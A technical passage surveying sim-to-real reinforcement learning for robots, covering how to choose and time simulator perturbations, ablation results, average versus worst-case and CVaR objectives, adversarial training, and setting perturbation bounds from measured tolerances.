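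When a factor spans a wide range, its sampling distribution also matters. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies joint stiffness and damping by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 3. The factor averages 1.65 and exceeds 1 in 74% of draws, so the policy trains mostly on joints that are stiffer or more heavily damped than nominal. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) draws multiplicative factors uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which would put about 48% of draws from this range above nominal.

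**Observation.** A simple sensor model that covers lag, bias and noise is

oₜ = xₜ₋ℓ + δ + εₜ.

The policy receives the state from ℓ steps ago, plus a constant bias δ and a noise term εₜ that changes at every step. *DeXtreme* (2022), which trained a robot hand to turn a cube, adds the same two-part noise to observations and actions. *Sequential Dexterity* sets the changing part of its observation noise to twice the level of the constant part.

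If the simulated lag varies, the policy can receive an older observation after a newer one. In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022) store the exact observations, draw a lag, and interpolate between the stored observations just before and after the delayed time. If the result would be older than the previous observation, the policy gets the previous one again. A simulator can also repeat the last value to model dropout, where a reading fails to arrive. If it returns zero instead, the policy learns to react to a signal that the real sensor may never produce.

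**Execution.** The command that reaches the motors can be modelled as

uₜ = clip(k · aₜ₋d, −u_max, u_max),

where a is the policy's action, d the delay, k the motor's strength relative to nominal and u_max the most it can deliver. The function clip cuts off anything beyond that limit, which is what engineers call saturation. The order of operations matters. If the simulator clips the action first and multiplies by k = 1.2 afterwards, the policy can train with 20% more torque than the motor has.

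The humanoid policies issue a command every 8 ms, and training delays it by up to 10 ms. Two of the methods in that study also varied motor strength by 20% either way. "Sticky actions", a technique from video-game benchmarks, simulate lost commands by randomly repeating the old action instead of applying the new one. The tactile-manipulation team used them at a rate of 10% to cover timing errors. If the losses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1%, so this hardly prepares a policy for a radio link that fails for half a second. That would need a perturbation that starts rarely and then lasts.

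### How often each quantity should change

A perturbation with a sensible range can still have almost no effect if it changes too fast. Suppose a simulator redraws the motor's strength at every step, uniformly within 20% of nominal. Each draw has a standard deviation of 11.5%, but the average over 100 steps (two seconds at 50 commands a second) has a standard deviation of only 1.15%. The policy therefore almost never trains with a motor that is 20% weak for the whole two seconds.

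An exploit can survive this way. Suppose an exploit works whenever the average strength over those 100 steps is within 2% of nominal. It works in about 92% of episodes with a new draw at every step, but in only 10% with one draw per episode. If it earns 15 when it works and nothing otherwise, it averages 13.8 with per-step draws, which beats an honest policy that always earns 10. With one draw per episode, it averages only 1.5.

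Sensor errors average out in the same way. If a policy averages n readings of something that is not moving, the variance of its error is

σ_δ² + σ_ε² / n,

where σ_δ and σ_ε are the standard deviations of the bias and the noise. With noise of 1 cm and no bias, 25 readings bring the typical error down to 2 mm. A policy trained on such noise can learn to wait and average. But a camera mounted 1 cm out of place gives the same wrong answer every time, and the waiting gains nothing.

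Changing a quantity too slowly causes the opposite problem. If friction stays constant within every training episode, a policy with memory can estimate it in the first few steps and then rely on it. It may fail when a real robot walks from carpet onto tiles. For quantities that drift, such as motor strength as a battery drains, the simulator can use

zₜ₊₁ = ρ zₜ + √(1 − ρ²) · σ · εₜ,

where z is the deviation from nominal, σ its long-run standard deviation, εₜ a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and ρ a number just below 1. The deviation persists for roughly 1/(1 − ρ) steps, so at 50 steps a second ρ = 0.999 gives a drift over about 20 seconds.

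| Quantity | When to redraw it | Risk with other timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, size, camera position | Every episode | If redrawn every step, the errors average out |
| Motor strength, surface friction | Every episode, with drift or sudden changes inside it | If constant, the policy can measure it once and stop checking |
| Sensor noise | Every step | If constant, it becomes an offset that the policy can learn to subtract |
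| Delay | A base value every episode, plus variation at every step | If always the same, the policy can time its actions to it exactly |
| Outside pushes | At irregular times | If regular, the policy can brace for them |

Published schemes mostly follow this pattern. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) holds masses, damping and friction constant within an episode but changes the sensor noise and the interval between actions at every step. *DeXtreme* adds random delays to an action delay that is fixed for the episode. It also leaves some simulated robots without added noise, because the real hand's readings have no artificial noise. The humanoid study lists a fixed interval of four seconds between pushes. A policy with memory could learn this interval, although the study does not report that any did.

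*Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* draws joint stiffness and damping once for each simulated robot and keeps them throughout training, so the policy trains on a fixed sample of simulators. This causes little trouble with thousands of robots in parallel, but with only a dozen, the policy could overfit to those twelve simulators, and its training score would be too high because of the bias described by Muratore and colleagues' formula.

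### What happened when researchers left perturbations out

The 2017 study trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target, with 95 randomised parameters. The policy trained with all the variation succeeded in 89% of trials on the real arm. The team then retrained the policy several times, each time without one kind of variation. Fixing the masses of the arm's links lowered success to 64%, and fixing the puck's friction lowered it to 48%. Timing and sensing mattered more here than these physical quantities, which people usually think of first. Fixing the interval between actions lowered success to 29%, and removing the observation noise lowered it to 25%.

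The ranking was different for OpenAI's robot hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) counted how many times in a row the real hand could rotate an object to a requested position. The median was 13 with every randomisation in training. Removing only observation noise lowered it to 8.5, and removing only the randomised physics lowered it to 2. The median was also 2 without the perturbations for effects that the simulator did not model, and 0 with no randomisation at all. The result for observation noise is uncertain, because the ten trials without it ranged from 1 to 45 successes. The drop from removing randomised physics is much clearer, since no trial got past 7.

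Valassakis and colleagues questioned whether individual parameters need to be perturbed at all. They trained a seven-joint arm to reach a point, push a puck, and tilt a plate so that an object slides to a target. Their random-force method leaves every parameter at its nominal value and adds a new random force to each moving part of the simulation at every step. It had 7 to 13 settings to tune, compared with 31 to 67 for full parameter randomisation, and tuning took a few hours instead of several days. The table gives results on the real arm for policies without memory.

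| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Object fell off plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Parameter randomisation | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces and observation noise | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

These percentages come from 21 trials each for reaching and pushing and only 7 for sliding. Valassakis and colleagues conclude that random forces, the simple method, did no worse under limited tuning. They do not claim that random forces are better, because the ranking changed when they compared returns instead of success rates. Parameter randomisation also made the task harder to learn. The pushing policy trained with it succeeded in only 55% of trials in the randomised simulator, so its poor result on the real arm was partly a training failure.

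Random forces performed well, which is hard to reconcile with the averaging argument above, since forces with a mean of zero cancel out over time. They still push the arm off its planned path, so the policy has to learn to recover from wherever the arm ends up. That may be enough when the arm is slow and the policy can observe the target, but it would not teach a policy to handle a motor that is always weak.

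The two pushing experiments gave opposite results on observation noise. In the 2017 study, success collapsed without it in training, while Valassakis and colleagues got worse results when they added it, from 81% to 38%. One difference is that the 2017 policy had a memory and theirs did not. But when they gave their policies a memory, most did worse, perhaps because episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for the policies to learn much about the dynamics. Valassakis and colleagues also suspect their noise ranges needed more tuning.

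Xie and colleagues tested whether unnecessary perturbation does harm. On the Laikago, randomising mass, inertia, motor gain and delay together lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, in simulation and on the real robot. Randomising the delay alone, up to 20 ms, raised the longest delay the policy could handle from 17 to 32 ms. They advise looking for the parameters that cause failures and randomising only those.

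They also found failures that randomisation did not fix. Policies without an estimate of the body's velocity fell sideways on the real robot, whether or not training had varied the dynamics, and training with sideways pushes did not help. Policies with stiff joint control, at four times the usual gain, also failed. With soft control, the target angle acts more like a force command, and the robot copes better when a foot lands earlier or later than expected. Both problems were fixed by changing the controller's design, a solution that an engineer who only widened the perturbations would have missed.

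A perturbation that helps at one setting can hurt at another. Josifovski and colleagues had an industrial arm use two of its joints to reach a target and stay there. They varied lag, motor response and sensor noise over deliberately unrealistic ranges, with lags of up to a second. Their rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

| Training | Simulation, fast training | Real arm, fast training | Simulation, slow training | Real arm, slow training |
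|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | −72 | −143 | −79 | −129 |
| All three together | −96 | −109 | −159 | −197 |

The fully randomised policy performed best on the real arm when joint speed in training was limited to 1 radian per second. When the limit was about a third of that, it performed far worse than the policy trained without randomisation, because the slower joints made it harder to find a good policy under the same perturbations. Training first on the nominal simulator and then on one perturbation at a time gave more consistent results, scoring between −113 and −133 on the real arm with the higher limit and between −115 and −135 with the lower one, depending on the order. These scores are for the best policy of each kind, and Josifovski and colleagues say they would need more trials on the robot to know whether the differences are statistically significant.

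No group of parameters was the most important to perturb in all of these experiments. A perturbation seems to help when the real error is larger than the policy's margin for it. The Laikago had a delay of 4 ms and a margin of 17 ms, so it did not need delay perturbations. The pushing arm apparently had little margin for irregular timing. Other robots and tasks will differ, so the one-at-a-time test is worth running before copying a published list of parameters.

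### Joint torques for errors that no parameter describes

That test can only vary parameters the simulator exposes. Many simulators have no parameter for gear flex or for motor friction that depends on position. The humanoid team's torque disturbances are meant to cover such errors. The argument for them starts from the fact that ordinary parameter randomisation already amounts to a torque disturbance.

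Take the equation of motion above and split each term into its nominal value, marked with a bar, and a deviation, marked with a tilde. Moving the deviations to the right-hand side gives

M̄ q̈ + C̄ + Ḡ + τ̄_contact = τ + τ_DR,

τ_DR = τ̃_motor − (M̃ q̈ + C̃ + G̃ + τ̃_contact).

A simulator with altered parameters moves exactly like the nominal one with an extra torque τ_DR at the joints. For example, gravity exerts a torque of 5.9 Nm on the joint of a 2 kg link held horizontally with its centre of mass 0.3 m from the joint. Making the link 10% heavier has the same effect as adding 0.59 Nm to that torque, plus a further torque whenever the link accelerates.

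The simulator's equations limit the forms τ_DR can take, so varying the body parameters could not imitate joint stiffness, whose torque grows as the joint moves away from its rest position. The team replaces τ_DR with an untrained neural network that takes the robot's state as input and outputs a torque. The simulator draws the network's weights at random at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The relation between state and torque therefore changes from one episode to the next, but within an episode a given state always produces the same torque. Random forces that change at every step don't have this consistency.

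The network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and its output cannot exceed 50 Nm at a joint or 80 N on the robot's base. It has no constant terms, so a zero input gives a zero disturbance, on the assumption that the simulator is most accurate when the robot stands still in its default pose without contact. This avoids the problem of the cart that starts moving with its motor off. Only half of the simulated robots receive the disturbance, because the policies need undisturbed practice to learn a proper gait. *DeXtreme* used a similar idea earlier, in 2022, for unmodelled dynamics and called it a Random Network Adversary.

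The team compared this method with ordinary parameter randomisation and an extended form of random-force injection, training each several times from different random starts. One simulated test combined soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet, none of which had appeared in training. All three policies trained with parameter randomisation fell within 6 seconds. Two of the three random-force policies fell, after 12 and 52 seconds. All three torque-network policies were still walking after a minute, although they averaged only 0.47 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s.

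In another test, the team widened the ordinary parameter ranges by 10%. The torque-network policy completed 98.4% of 2,048 episodes, compared with 89.5% for the policy trained on those parameters and 77.9% for the random-force policy.

On the real robot, which weighs about 100 kg, all three methods did about equally well on the laboratory floor but differed on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with parameter randomisation fell on the mat, the random-force policies had mixed results, and every torque-network policy crossed it.

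The comparison probably makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. In one of the simulated tests, the policies trained with parameter randomisation already walked poorly under nominal conditions, averaging only 0.42 m/s, about half the commanded speed. The team tried narrower and wider randomisation ranges, but better tuning might still close part of the gap. A random network's disturbances are also not guaranteed to resemble the real error. Because they are smooth and limited to 50 Nm, they may miss abrupt effects such as a slipping gear.

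Perturbing joint torques cannot replace perturbing sensing or timing. The humanoid team randomised the delay separately in all three methods, and a policy that relies on a camera would also need observation perturbations.

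## Choosing between random perturbations and worst-case ones

After deciding what to vary, an engineer has to choose how to score a policy across the variants. Domain randomisation uses the average return, and worst-case training uses the lowest. A third option is to average the return over the worst few variants. These scores can rank the same policies differently, so the choice affects which behaviour training produces.

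### Average, worst fraction and minimum

Let J(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π in the simulator variant with parameters ξ. The three objectives are:

- the average of J(π, ξ) over variants drawn from the perturbation set
- the conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, which is the average over the worst fraction α of the draws
- the minimum of J(π, ξ) over the whole perturbation set

Suppose the set contains five equally likely variants and training has to choose between two policies.

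| Policy | Returns in the five variants | Average | Average of the worst two | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 12, 12, 12, 0 | 9.6 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8 |

Training on the average selects P, and training on either of the other scores selects Q.

CVaR covers the range between the other two objectives. It equals the average at α = 1 and the minimum at α = 0.2, which covers a single variant here. Between those values, P scores 12 − 2.4/α and Q scores 9 − 0.2/α. The two are equal at α ≈ 0.73, so Q scores higher when the engineer averages over less than the worst 73% of variants.

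The minimum does not depend on how likely each variant is. If the fifth variant came up in only 1% of episodes, P would average 11.88 and Q 8.99. On the worst 10% of draws, P would average 10.8 and Q 8.9, but the minima would still be 0 and 8. This is a weakness if the engineer knows how often each variant occurs, but an advantage if the engineer knows only the range of a parameter, because any average would then depend on a made-up distribution.

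*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that CVaR training is equivalent to a game against a limited adversary. The adversary can multiply the probability of each possible next state, but the product of its multipliers along a run cannot exceed a budget η. The policy that does best against this adversary has the highest CVaR at α = 1/η.

In the example, drawing the variant can count as the first transition. A budget of 2.5 lets the adversary raise a variant's probability from 0.2 to 0.5. Against P, it assigns probability 0.5 to the variant where P earns nothing and 0.5 to another, so P averages 6, the same as its average over its two worst variants. With a budget of 1, the adversary can't change the probabilities, and with a budget of 5, it can make the worst variant certain.

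Godbout and colleagues apply CVaR to the returns of single episodes rather than to each variant's expected return. If a policy earns either 0 or 20 in some variant, with equal probability, its expected return there is a decent 10, but the half of its episodes that earn 0 count towards the worst fraction.

### Robust Markov decision processes and rectangularity

In 2005, Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, formulated the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition rule with a set 𝒫 of rules. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return under the least favourable rule in the set.

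Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, describe the usual way to build such a set. For each state s and action a, the designer allows every distribution over next states that lies within a distance ρ of the nominal one. Call this collection 𝒫(s, a). If only the transitions are uncertain, the best achievable worst-case values satisfy

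Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ p(s′) V(s′),

V(s) = max_a Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the value of state s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there, and R is the reward. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same form but uses the nominal distribution where this one takes a minimum. Applying the two lines repeatedly, starting from any guess for V, converges to the robust values.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. In the nominal simulator, the action is worth 9γ. If ρ allows a total variation distance of 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, and the action is worth 8γ.

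The minimum is easy to compute because the adversary's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. This property, called rectangularity, splits one large minimisation over entire transition rules into many small ones. Without some such structure, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

A rectangular adversary makes training more pessimistic than necessary whenever the real uncertainty is about one fixed quantity. Suppose a robot climbs a ramp and then pushes a crate, all on the same flooring, whose friction is either low or high. Out of a possible 10 points, the robot loses 4 on the ramp if friction is low, because its feet slip, or 4 at the crate if friction is high, so it scores 6 either way. A rectangular adversary can make the floor slippery on the ramp and sticky at the crate, which reduces the score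 to 2. If a detour would score 5 at any friction, robust planning takes the detour, even though the original route would score 6 on any floor that could exist.

A rectangular set suits disturbances that change from place to place or moment to moment, such as gusts of wind or patches of ice, but it is a poor fit for fixed quantities such as a robot's mass. It also removes the benefit of measuring friction early in a run, because friction can differ at the next state.

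### Drawing variants at random

Neural-network training can't visit every state, so practical methods either sample perturbations or train an adversary to find them. Domain randomisation has the simplest training loop. The learner runs the policy in a randomly drawn variant of the simulator, updates the policy to increase the return, and repeats with a new variant.

With uniform sampling, a policy can train mostly on easy variants. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) varied the engine strength of a simulated lunar lander from 8 to 20, with a nominal value of 13. Weak engines made landing harder, but only a quarter of uniform draws fall between 8 and 11. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the full range than one trained uniformly on all of it.

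The method learns which variants to draw. A second learner proposes variants, and the main policy trains only on those. The method also runs the current policy in the nominal simulator and trains a classifier to tell these runs from the ones in the proposed variants. The second learner earns more reward when the classifier can tell them apart. As the main policy improves in one region of the perturbation set, its runs there start to resemble the nominal ones, the second learner's reward falls, and it proposes variants from other regions. On the lander, the draws stayed roughly uniform for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until about 800,000, and finally moved to weak ones.

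Mehta and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push a puck. The puck kept sliding after contact in only 25% of the training variants. The learned sampler favoured the hardest of these, and the policy trained with it beat the uniformly trained one in all but one of the test regions. The uniformly trained policy lost some of the skill it had acquired early in training.

The classifier responds to any difference from the nominal run, including harmless ones, so a variant in which the robot moves differently but succeeds can also be sampled more often. The policy's training score also gives more weight to variants that change the policy's behaviour than an average over the original distribution would, so the method falls somewhere between average-return and worst-case training.

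Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced EPOpt in 2016. In each round, it draws a batch of simulator variants, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy only on the fraction α of runs with the lowest returns, which makes CVaR the objective. With a batch of 100 runs and α = 10%, the policy learns from ten runs, and the other 90 only set the cut-off.

### Training against an adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) adds a second policy that pushes the robot with forces up to a set limit. The adversary's reward is the negative of the main policy's reward. Training alternates between the two policies, starting with the main one, and holds one fixed while the other improves. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a version that pushes the foot of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with up to 5 N.

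Action-robust reinforcement learning (Tessler and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of alternation, but the adversary interferes with commands. In one version, its action replaces the policy's with probability α. In the other, the robot always executes a mixture,

(1 − α) · a + α · a′,

where a is the policy's action and a′ is the adversary's. With α = 0.1, a full forward command of 1 and an opposing command of −1 give 0.8. The first version resembles occasional loss of control, and the second resembles a motor that is persistently weak or biased.

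In observation-robust reinforcement learning, the adversary can change each component of the policy's observation by at most ε, but it can't change the true state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) formalised this problem and proved that the loss in return is limited if the policy's actions change little between nearby observations. At each update, their method searches for the observation within ε that changes the policy's output most and penalises the size of that change.

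Smooth behaviour is not always enough, because a policy may need to avoid a danger that is still many steps away. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. In fog, the wide bridge is the better choice, and the policy has to choose it well before any single step becomes dangerous. For this reason ATLA, a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, also trains the observation adversary by reinforcement learning, so that it can plan to cause long-term harm. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary.

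This alternation roughly doubles the number of simulator steps, because each learner needs fresh runs against the other's latest version. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra runs. Because the adversary loses whatever the policy gains, they can reverse the sign of the policy's estimate of future return and use it as the adversary's estimate, so the adversary needs no separate training by trial and error.

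Worst-case parameter search (Tanabe and colleagues, 2022) looks for the values of simulator parameters, such as mass and friction, that give the policy the lowest return. It gives these parameters as an extra input to the critic, the network that predicts the return. In each round, the method collects runs, updates the critic, moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the predicted return, and updates the policy to raise the return at those parameters. It keeps several candidates for the worst case because improving the policy can move the worst case to a distant part of the perturbation set.

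This search moves whole-system parameters, so it avoids the problem of the floor that changes between the ramp and the crate.

### When domain randomisation provably works

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analyse an idealised form of domain randomisation. The simulator draws a variant uniformly at the start of each episode and doesn't reveal which one. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use the full history of the episode. They then ask how much less return this policy earns on the real system than the best possible policy for that system.

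The theory requires the perturbation set to contain the real system. It also requires that, in every variant, some policy can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. An episode lasts H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the largest possible loss is H.

| Perturbation set | How the maximum loss grows with H |
|---|---|
| M variants, each pair clearly different for some state and action | As a power of log H |
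| M variants, some perhaps nearly identical | As √H, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Infinitely many variants, with returns that change smoothly near the real system | As √H, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| No limit D on the time between states | In the worst case, in proportion to H |

In the first three cases, the loss per step approaches zero as episodes get longer. The √H rate is the best possible in general, because Chen and colleagues (2021) construct sets of M variants in which every policy can lose on the order of √(DMH).

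The first step of the proof shows that averaging limits the average loss across variants but allows a larger loss in a single one. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M variants, compared with the best policy for that variant. The domain-randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C. Losses can't be negative, so the most it can lose in one variant is the whole total, M × C, and that variant may be the real system.

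In the example with P and Q, suppose the best possible returns are 12, 12, 12, 12 and 8. Q never loses more than 3, so the argument guarantees that P loses at most 15. P actually loses 8 in the fifth variant.

The rest of the proof constructs a policy that loses little in every variant. If the variants are clearly different, this policy first tries the actions whose outcomes distinguish them, rules out the variants that don't fit, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. It needs memory to do this. Suppose a machine delivers a part when the robot presses the correct one of two buttons, and the correct button differs between two variants. Over 1,000 presses, a policy without memory that always presses the left button collects 1,000 parts in one variant and none in the other. A policy that remembers the result of its first press can switch buttons if no part arrives, so it misses at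 most one part.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that, in practice, memory reduces the influence of a single corrupted observation and lets a network detect that the dynamics have changed. The theory is about long runs, so the poor results that Valassakis and colleagues got with memory in short episodes don't contradict it.

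The bounds describe how the loss grows but are too loose to predict its size. With M = 10, D = 10 and the unknown constant set to 1, the √H bound falls below the trivial limit of H only after about 1.7 million steps, which is more than nine hours at 50 commands a second. The limit on travel time between states also excludes a legged robot that can't get up after a fall.

For infinite sets of variants, the main term in the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a variant close to the real system. If a close variant is one with every parameter in the right tenth of its range, that probability is 10% with one parameter and 0.1% with three. Randomising a parameter unnecessarily therefore weakens the guarantee.

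### What RobustRLlib found

The RobustRLlib benchmark compares random and adversarial training on simulated tasks, which the theory doesn't do. In its main comparison, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 20 algorithms, 14 of them robust, and tested the finished policies under 220 perturbation settings. The tasks covered locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Each algorithm had five training runs, with 20 test episodes per setting. Scores are scaled so that a low reference, such as a random policy, gets 0 and a high one, such as an expert, gets 100. A policy can score below 0 or above 100.

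Robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations and by 5.1 under the most severe, where both groups scored lower. On three walking and running robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. The domain randomisation policies were trained on variations of 10% in these quantities, so three of the four levels tested them outside their perturbation set. The advantage therefore shrank partly because of the range of variation chosen for training.

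A second test subjected Hopper to 22 perturbations of its dynamics, observations, actions and timing. Among the methods that trained by interacting with the simulator, domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics and delays, although its training had not varied the delay. ATLA-SA, which combines the observation adversary with a smoothness penalty and a memory of 100 steps, did best under changed observations and actions. The kind of perturbation a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed best.

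Several confounders weaken the apparent case for random perturbations of dynamics and adversarial perturbations of sensing. ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps and the randomised policy for 1 million. Domain randomisation also used a different base algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. Schott and colleagues cite a proof by Eysenbach and Levine that such training gives some robustness by itself. SAC-type methods also generally did better on the benchmark's locomotion tasks.

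The benchmark's overall scores are averages over perturbations, and domain randomisation maximises something close to that average. Worst-case training gives up average return to protect the minimum return, so an average can hide its main benefit. The benchmark also omits EPOpt, action-robust training and worst-case parameter search.

Averages are also a poor guide to whether a policy stays within safety limits. In a drawer-opening task, all five methods used the same base algorithm and number of training interactions. Domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, which trains with a penalty on uncertain safety costs. But 84% of SPiDR's episodes stayed within the budget for joint-limit violations, while none of domain randomisation's did.

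Combined perturbations remain hard for every approach. Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ATLA-SA and the strongest method trained on fixed data with several kinds of perturbation at once. Both fell below half their nominal scores on a hopping task and a pushing task.

### Excess caution, unstable training and missed failures

Critics of worst-case training say it produces overly conservative policies, because a single implausible variant can determine the result. In the extreme case, the perturbation set includes a variant that no policy can handle. For example, the lunar lander can't land with an engine strength below 7.5. If the range started at 7, every policy would fail in the worst case, and worst-case performance would no longer separate good policies from bad ones.

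Removing impossible variants solves that problem, and tying parameters together removes combinations such as the floor that is slippery and sticky at once. CVaR also helps, because it limits the influence of any one rare variant. Another option is to score each policy by its loss relative to the best possible return in the same variant. If the best returns are again 12, 12, 12, 12 and 8, the largest loss is 8 for P and 3 for Q. An unsolvable sixth variant would add a loss of 0 to both and not change the ranking. The drawback is that the engineer has to estimate the best return for each variant, which may mean training a separate policy for each one.

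Adversarial training is also unstable because each learner's task changes as the other improves. If a policy learns to brace against pushes from the left, the adversary may switch to pushing from the right, and the two can keep cycling as the policy relearns. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that Pinto and colleagues' method has no theoretical guarantee, although its policies are robust in experiments.

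Godbout and colleagues respond by updating the adversary several times for each policy update, so the policy always trains against a nearly optimal opponent. If the two learners come within ε of the game's equilibrium, the policy's CVaR is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee holds only if the networks can represent the optimal players and the adversary can alter the simulator's transition probabilities directly.

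RobustRLlib takes the opposite approach with force adversaries on its harder tasks. In one version for a car-racing game, the main policy gets five blocks of updates for each one the adversary gets, and the adversary has a warm-up of 300,000 steps and applies no force half the time. The difference makes sense because a strong adversary gives a better estimate of the worst case, but a policy that fails in every episode has little to learn from. The adversary therefore needs to be weak early in training, although the guarantee applies only once it is strong.

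Random sampling, by contrast, can miss rare failures. Suppose a policy that uses an exploit earns 0 when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range and delay is in the highest tenth, and 15 otherwise. A policy that doesn't use the exploit always earns 10. The exploit fails in 1% of variants, so a batch of 100 draws has a 37% chance of missing them all.

Drawing more variants doesn't fix this, because the exploit's true average is 14.85, high enough that training on average return correctly favors it. Even the average over the worst 10% is 13.5. CVaR rejects the exploit only when α is below 3%, which leaves at most two or three runs from a batch of 100 for each update. Learned sampling could help by drawing more often from the corner where the exploit fails.

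An adversary can find the corner with far fewer runs, provided the return starts to fall before the parameters reach it. If the exploit works perfectly up to the edge, the predicted return is flat and the search has no direction to follow. Starting the search from several points makes it more likely to find the corner. An engineer can also add the extreme combinations to training by hand, but the number of combinations doubles with each added parameter, from four for two parameters to 1,024 for ten.

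### Which objective fits which task

Average return suits tasks where failures do little harm and the sampled perturbations reflect how often conditions occur in practice. A warehouse operator with hundreds of sorting robots may reasonably prefer P to Q if a person can restart the robot that fails. Average-return training is the simplest method to run and did well in the benchmark, so it is a sensible method to try first, preferably with a policy that has memory if the episodes are long enough to use it.

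CVaR fits when occasional large losses matter and the engineer has a rough idea of how likely the variants are. The level α should follow from the failures that the engineer wants to exclude. If an exploit earns E but gets nothing in a fraction p of variants, and an honest policy always earns H, CVaR prefers the honest policy when

α < p · E / (E − H).

Each update then needs enough runs for the worst fraction to contain more than a handful.

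Optimizing the minimum return is appropriate when a single failure is unacceptable or when only a parameter's bounds are known. It also removes the narrow exploits described earlier with a smaller perturbation budget than optimizing the average does. But every variant in the perturbation set must be plausible and solvable, because a single variant that isn't can determine the minimum.

The choice of adversary depends on whether the real error stays fixed or changes over time. An unknown mass calls for a search over fixed parameters, while gusts or sensor faults call for an adversary that acts at every step. Training can also combine random and worst-case perturbations, for example by drawing masses at random and using the worst observation error for each draw. This suits a robot whose payload has a known distribution but whose sensor errors have only known limits.

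## Setting the bounds from measured model error

Some engineers adjust the perturbation budget until the policy performs well. Engineers can also set the budget from measurements of the real system and justify it with evidence of coverage, meaning that the perturbation set contains the real system.

Coverage matters most for worst-case training. Write 𝒫 for the perturbation set and P* for the real transition rule. If P* belongs to 𝒫, every policy π satisfies

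min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J(π, P) ≤ J(π, P*),

because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at one of its members. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the real system, the real return has at least a 95% chance of matching or exceeding the worst-case score. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, call such a score a safe return estimate. The inequality holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for whichever policy training selects. The score has to be the true minimum, though. If the adversary misses the worst variant, the score can be too high again.

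Training on average return benefits less from bounds that include the real system's values. In the friction example, a budget of 25% included the real friction, but the broad exploit still had the higher average return.

A very large set of perturbations would cover the real system, but a policy trained on it would perform worse. The engineer therefore wants the smallest set with enough coverage.

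### Tolerances and repeated measurements

The easiest place to get bounds is the manufacturer's data sheet. If a robot's link consists of five parts, each within 10 g of its stated mass, the link is within 50 g of its stated total mass. Engineers often combine tolerances as a root sum of squares instead, which gives √5 × 10 ≈ 22 g. This assumes that the parts' errors are independent, which is false if a batch of castings all come out heavy. Tolerances also describe parts as they leave the factory, before wear, repairs and added cables. Bounds based on tolerances suit a policy that will run on many copies of a robot, but for a single robot, weighing the link gives a tighter bound.

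Quantities such as friction need repeated measurements. Suppose an engineer measures the friction of 25 randomly chosen floors and gets a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If friction is normally distributed across floors, the engineer can compute three different intervals from these data.

| Question | Interval | Half-width | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the average friction of all such floors? | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 2.064 × 0.05 / √25 ≈ 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
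| What friction will the next floor have? | 95% prediction interval | 2.064 × 0.05 × √(1 + 1/25) ≈ 0.11 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Which range contains at least 95% of floors? | Tolerance interval, with 95% confidence | 2.631 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

The factors 2.064 and 2.631 come from standard statistical tables for 25 measurements. A policy that has to work on many floors needs the tolerance interval, because using the confidence interval as the budget would leave about two thirds of the floors outside the perturbation set.

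Taking 100 measurements shrinks the confidence interval to ±0.01, but the tolerance interval only to ±0.11. With more data, the confidence interval keeps shrinking towards zero, while the tolerance interval can never get much below ±0.10 because the floors themselves differ.

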